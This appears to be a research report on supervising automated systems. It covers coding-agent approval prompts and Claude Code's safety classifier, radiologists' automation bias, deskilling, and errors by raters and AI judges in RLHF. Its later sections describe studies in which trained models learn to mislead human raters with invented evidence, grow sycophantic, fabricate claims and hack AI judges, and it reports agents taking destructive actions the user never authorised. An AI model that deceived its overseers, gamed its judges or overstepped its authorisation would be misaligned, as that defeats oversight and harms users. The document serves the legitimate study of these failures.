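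### New and experienced users

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they step in more often while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions or more. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Part of the rise in automatic approval may have nothing to do with judgement. Anthropic notes that the product required manual approval by default, so users had to change the setting to give the agent more independence.

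Watching an agent and interrupting it works well for mistakes that unfold slowly, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in a second. The figures don't show how many interruptions stopped something harmful.

Expertise helps people get good results. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a model rated each user's expertise at the task. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, 15% of novice sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code to show for it, compared with 5% to 7% of other users. But the rating partly reflected what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so it was not fully independent of how well they checked.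 The study didn't measure approvals, but it found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, which leaves the expert with more to supervise.

People who are careful at one kind of checking aren't reliably careful at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reviewer can reread code after the agent has finished, but has to predict what a command will do before it runs, and its effects may never appear in the code.

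Developers who knew about the risks didn't report more careful approval either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, against 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, and some of the approvals may have been reasonable. The survey gives no support to the idea that awareness training alone would fix the problem, though it also doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, looks more promising, since developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

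### Handing the routine checks to a classifier

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards.

Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines it again with step-by-step reasoning. Auto mode also suspends any standing approvals broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, such as permission to run any Python script.

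The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. When the classifier blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. People therefore see far fewer requests, and the ones they see are more likely to need thought.

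Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less decisively than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

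### What the classifier misses

In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at Anthropic. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick first decision alone missed 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second look cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through.

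In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed set of code changes. It doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

An outside test found far more misses when requests were vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. The equivalent checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 excessive actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. Using a stronger model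 as the checker did not reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

These tasks were ambiguous by design, so the rates don't apply to everyday work. In 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the agent broke a rule, such as one about whose files it was allowed to delete, that was neither in the request nor in anything it had read. An expert with the same information could not have known the rule either. The person who made the request would have known it, so even an unskilled user has one advantage over any classifier.

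That knowledge is most useful at the start of the task. Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's classifier then missed 8% of the excessive actions, compared with 67% when it judged the original requests a second time. It also blocked 2% of legitimate actions instead of 42%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with these statements, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, and real users will sometimes leave out a condition that matters. Still, it is easier to write "delete only the old branches on my own computer" than to interpret `git push origin --delete`.

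### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises users to manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas an engineer who picks out a few important commands can spend more time on each. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on live cloud systems and verifies each action himself.

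The advice works only for people who recognise a high-stakes change, and the novice with the old branches may not know that the shared server is involved. Limits outside the approval prompt can protect that user. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and GitHub's coding agent can't push changes directly to a project's main branch. If the shared server blocked branch deletion, approving the command would do no harm, but someone with the authority to change that setting would then have to remove the branches that really were old.

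## Doctors reading scans with AI suggestions

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) with AI help also have to accept or overrule a machine. Unlike most people who answer a coding agent's prompts, they have trained for years and have the evidence on the screen. Researchers have tested doctors with different amounts of experience on this task, so we can see roughly how performance varies with skill.

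A radiologist checks a mammogram for signs of cancer and assigns it a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means cancer is very likely. The category largely determines whether the woman goes home, comes back early for another scan or has a biopsy. Some AI systems suggest a category. A suggestion that is too low can delay treatment, and one that is too high can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

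### An experiment with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
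| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy. When it was wrong, the least experienced doctors read about 20% of the mammograms correctly, and the middle group did barely better. The most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years' experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, read about 46% correctly, which was more than double the novices' rate but still less than half.

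Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. Weighting the rates in the table by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the most experienced. The first two groups would have done better by copying, because they lost more by overruling right suggestions than they gained by overruling wrong ones.

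The experiment doesn't show how much of the error the AI caused. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions on their own. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which could make their mistakes less harmful overall but harder to anticipate.

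### What newer systems do to readers

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same people with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms.

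Without AI, the median reader caught 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with AI they caught only 39%. Readers correctly cleared more of the AI's false alarms when they used it, 39% compared with 21% when they read the same mammograms unaided. In both cases, readers using AI recalled fewer women for further tests, so they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, and not only worse at seeing cancer. Every reader also did the AI round second, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the mammograms again.

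Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on mammograms with missed cancers when they had the AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it). In an earlier study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, described by Hall (2025), AI help increased the time spent looking at lesions and improved overall accuracy without lengthening the reading. The AI's marks may explain both results by drawing attention to some places and away from others.

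An AI tool that causes doctors to miss some cancers can still save lives if it helps them find enough others. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and using it lowers doctors' detection rate on those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Doctors would then miss about three more of every hundred cancers. To offset that loss, their detection rate on the other ninety would have to rise by about 3.6 percentage points.

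Large trials suggest that AI support can improve screening programmes overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work. The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't show how often a radiologist corrected the AI.

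Other recent studies also found that novices are easier to mislead, but their results differ on whether experts are misled at all. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. In 30 readings of the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers called 19 unremarkable without AI and 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

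Less skilled readers also often have more to gain from AI suggestions. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a study in which AI help raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists to about that of breast specialists. The generalists had a median of 19 years' experience and the specialists 11, so years in the job are a poor measure of skill at a particular check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the benefit shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased.

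### Changing what the reader sees

Many radiologists could immediately adopt the practice of reading a scan before opening the AI's answer. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, where he calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The advice is sensible, but he offers no trial evidence for it.

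In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their own reading, saw the AI's output and then reconsidered. When they changed a category, the reasons were fairly evenly split between noticing something they had overlooked, thanks to the AI, and simply trusting it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reading first therefore doesn't stop trainees from deferring to the AI. Experienced staff may have the opposite problem, since people who trust AI less can stick to a mistaken first decision. The procedure also requires everyone to look a second time.

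Another remedy is to show how confident the AI is. Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The product that Taib and colleagues tested already displayed suspicion scores. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI made three marks with low scores. Six of ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have helped these experienced readers dismiss the marks. But the product displayed only regions that scored at least 10, so a cancer that the AI overlooked could have no mark or score.

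Lowering that threshold would show readers more of the AI's uncertain findings, but reading would take longer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. If the marks caused the whole difference, they would add 15 minutes to a hundred readings, but some of it may arise because mammograms with more marks are harder to read.

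Explanations have produced the largest gain in accuracy, but it is unclear why. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and a short description. A control group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw the list were not significantly more accurate than the control group.

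Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis. The model was also right more often in the format with reasoning (80%) than in those without it (75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That comparison left out many of the cases where advice could matter most, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps.

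The result for the list is clearer. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but a list ranked for them may have the opposite effect. The list and the reasoning were also roughly 200 words each, about three times as long as the single diagnosis, and a busy radiologist would have to read that much for every case.

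General warnings look less promising. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, tried to prime radiologists with different attitudes towards AI and found no significant difference between the groups. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

A hospital can also hide the AI's suggestion from the doctor. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an arrangement in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. The remaining radiologist can work without seeing the AI's answer, although someone has to spend time on cases where the two disagree. A milder version would show the suggestion only when the radiologist asks for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used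 AI help more often when it was easier to get. An extra step might therefore reduce needless use, but a doctor who confidently overlooks a cancer has no reason to ask for the suggestion.

### Bainbridge's argument

All these remedies assume that the reader has independent judgement. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can remove the practice that such judgement depends on. She was writing mainly about industrial plant operators.

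Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, and both fade as the operator gets less practice. The operator also needs more skill than before, because the situations that remain are the difficult ones, where something has usually gone wrong already. Watching is hard too, because people can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

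The problem can stay hidden during the first generation of supervisors, because they learned to do the job by hand. The system relies on those skills, which their successors will never have had the chance to build. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The argument applies only partly to radiologists, who still look at every scan when AI only assists them. But they may get less practice at searching scans without AI marks to guide them.

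### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021. The software was then active on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

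Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra workload could be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. Those patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment didn't capture.

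The results of examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than at the same centres before they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software made up for only part of the loss, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be mostly a problem of attention, which might pass once the AI was gone.

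A Norwegian trial fits that possibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterward. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

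The trial can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some harm. Training with AI might also help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

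### Programmers who learn with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never build the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had to use Trio, a code library new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

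The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The largest difference was in debugging, the skill needed to find out why an AI's code fails. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

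Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more capable programmers may simply have asked better questions.

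Coding agents may leave even less for the user to learn from. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code, much like ordinary agent use, and the comparison group used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate code at first but understood it much less well. Among them, novices wrote code as accurate as more skilled students did, but scored lower on questions about how it worked. A manager who saw only the finished code couldn't tell which of these students were able to check the agent's next change.

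Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth, except among users linked to the rosters of elite contests. The data can't show which came first, because people who are learning slowly may turn to AI for help.

Nobody yet knows how common such losses are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but are small, while companies' usage data cover many people but record only what they do with AI. Finding out what people can still do alone requires observing them without AI. Budzyń and colleagues could do this because a trial was already switching the software off on some days.

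## Rating AI answers for training

When a rater approves a wrong answer during training, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers to everyone who uses it later, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may harm one patient. Training can amplify some kinds of mistake, so the protection a rater provides depends on which mistakes they make as well as how many.

### How a rating changes the model

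The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that training produces, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns choices into scores:

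P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If raters prefer A 80% of the time, A's reward must be about 1.39 higher than B's.

The main model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. In one common version, the main model writes eight answers to a problem, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight. The algorithm makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, whether or not they are correct.

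Suppose a rater prefers a legal answer because it cites a court case, and the case doesn't exist. The data records the rater's choice but not the reason for it. If enough raters do the same, the reward model will give high scores to answers with citations, including answers to questions no rater has seen. Training then pushes the main model to cite cases, whether real or invented.

Developers can also use an AI judge to score answers directly. This removes the human raters, but the judge's mistakes then become part of the reward.

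### Random and systematic errors

Some mistakes partly average out. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A 80% of the time, but one click in five records the opposite of what the rater meant. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Answer A still gets the higher reward, although its advantage shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. More ratings can make up for much of the lost signal.

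More ratings don't correct a weakness that raters share. In an invented example, raters approve 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones when the model sounds hesitant, but 90% and 50% when it sounds confident. A model that is right half the time can then raise its overall approval from 50% to 70% just by sounding confident. Extra ratings from the same people would only teach the reward model this preference more precisely.

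Even random errors do more damage on some pairs of answers than on others. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a public set of ratings and trained reward models on the result. Depending on the model, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the average difference in reward fell by half. In the smaller model, reversing 30% of the labels flipped 23% of preferences when Wu concentrated the errors on clear-cut pairs and 40% when they were on close calls. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information, flipped 44%.

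Raters are presumably more likely to make mistakes on close calls, so their errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones. Developers could also miss the damage, since reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy on the standard test by only 0.9 percentage points.

Wu also asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because an ordinary rating system would have recorded the original choice. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, which is a more direct sign of noise.

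AI judges share weaknesses too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to raise the model's score from an AI judge. The judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, so the program made the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The developers had tuned the judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it matched them on only 51.9% of the full set.

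### Human raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They compared the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions each.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a story, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

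The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's ratings of arguments about such stories, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

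| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False acceptances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters' error rate ended at 58.5% on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. To compare false acceptances fairly, the researchers counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

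The raters worked just as hard on the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both the trained and untrained models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained reading model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied more on their own simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but was easier to recognise as wrong.

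The experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped to use more skilled raters, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability or vary the time limit. Three minutes is also too short for even an expert reader to check a whole story.

### Bugs in the training setup

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report what they consider major bugs in the code.

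During training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. So the main model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check the answer it gave, which left almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument.

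They then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, the main model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the original instructions, as well as the missing text.

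The reanalysis tested only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the study with human raters. In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, meant to imitate raters who can't check everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

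The human judgements are still evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these models. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward depends almost entirely on how an answer sounds, which is an extreme version of what happens when a rater lacks the knowledge or time to check. It gives no reliable estimate of the effect in a well-built training system. The bugs weaken the programming result less than the reading results, because they were milder in the programming experiment and nobody has shown that fixing them there removes the effect.

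Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also support this point. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test set about online shopping, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biased ratings make the reward, and then the model's behaviour, favour agreeing with the user.

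Raters who are merely harder to convince may lead a model to invent more claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded for changing a listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, one model's invented claims had risen from about one per game to more than six. It used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for a model trained with a neutral listener. In signal detection terms, a stubborn listener demands more evidence but is no better at telling true from false, so a model can meet the demand with invented evidence.

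### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Giving raters far longer time limits had disappointing results in one experiment. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

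GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants averaged 74% without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer would have done about as well without the 16 hours of research.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". An expert in surgery could treat the lack of a contradiction as evidence because they would know where one should appear, but a novice may have looked in the wrong place.

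The list of research questions seems to have been too weak to fix this. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and participants had to work out which ones.

### What sandwiching can show

Researchers need to know when a rater is wrong, which is difficult if nobody knows the right answer. One way around this is sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the AI does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the AI, and the researchers mark the results against the experts' answers. If the AI's help brings non-experts close to the experts' level, the same kind of help might one day let experts supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

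In an encouraging early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than the model alone or people without it. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and suspected a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the others, scoring 55% on average. The model is right 65% of the time, equally often on questions the person knows and doesn't know. Together they would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 79%, without the person spotting a flaw in the model's reasoning. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

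In the transcripts for general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People who sent no messages were the most accurate. This fits the suspicion, but harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. A second task, about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, showed no such pattern. Prior knowledge would have been little use on that task.

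A preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias* used questions that few participants could answer alone. The 192 participants scored 55% unaided. After talking to a model, they scored 69%, or 73% if they had also read its arguments for both possible answers. The model alone scored 75%.

The model was wrong on one question per participant, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. So some non-experts can cross-examine a model successfully, but they did so in only about a fifth of the cases where the model was wrong. Judging by the overall scores, participants also rejected roughly 100 right answers, more than the number of wrong ones they corrected.

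Deference is worse for training than it looks from these scores, because a rater who defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer adds no information in those cases. Their ratings then just reward the model for what it already says.

### Small AI judges under pressure

Judge hacking is training that makes a model better at winning a judge's approval without making it more correct. Because AI judges can rate far more answers than people can, researchers can track this step by step during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did so with grade-school maths problems, for which the right answers are known.

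Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against eight judges in 12 pairings. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right, and the judge stayed the same throughout training.

The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded this. But accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing, and it fell sharply with weak judges. These are the results for the smaller model with four of the judges. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and it measures the judge's skill before training.

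| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Model's accuracy | Protection lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |

The last column compares how often each judge rejected wrong answers before training and late in training. The best judge was much harder to exploit than the others, but its rejection rate still fell from 84% to 53%, a relative drop of 37%. A judge's skill on ordinary answers, measured before training, therefore overstates the protection it will give once a model has trained against it.

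Most of the wrong answers were fluent solutions that a hurried person might also accept. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

To test whether the judge caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model then improved by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judges don't explain its failure to improve. However, its accuracy stayed at about 32% in this test, so its collapse under weak judges can be attributed to them.

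### The judge's skill or its lead over the model

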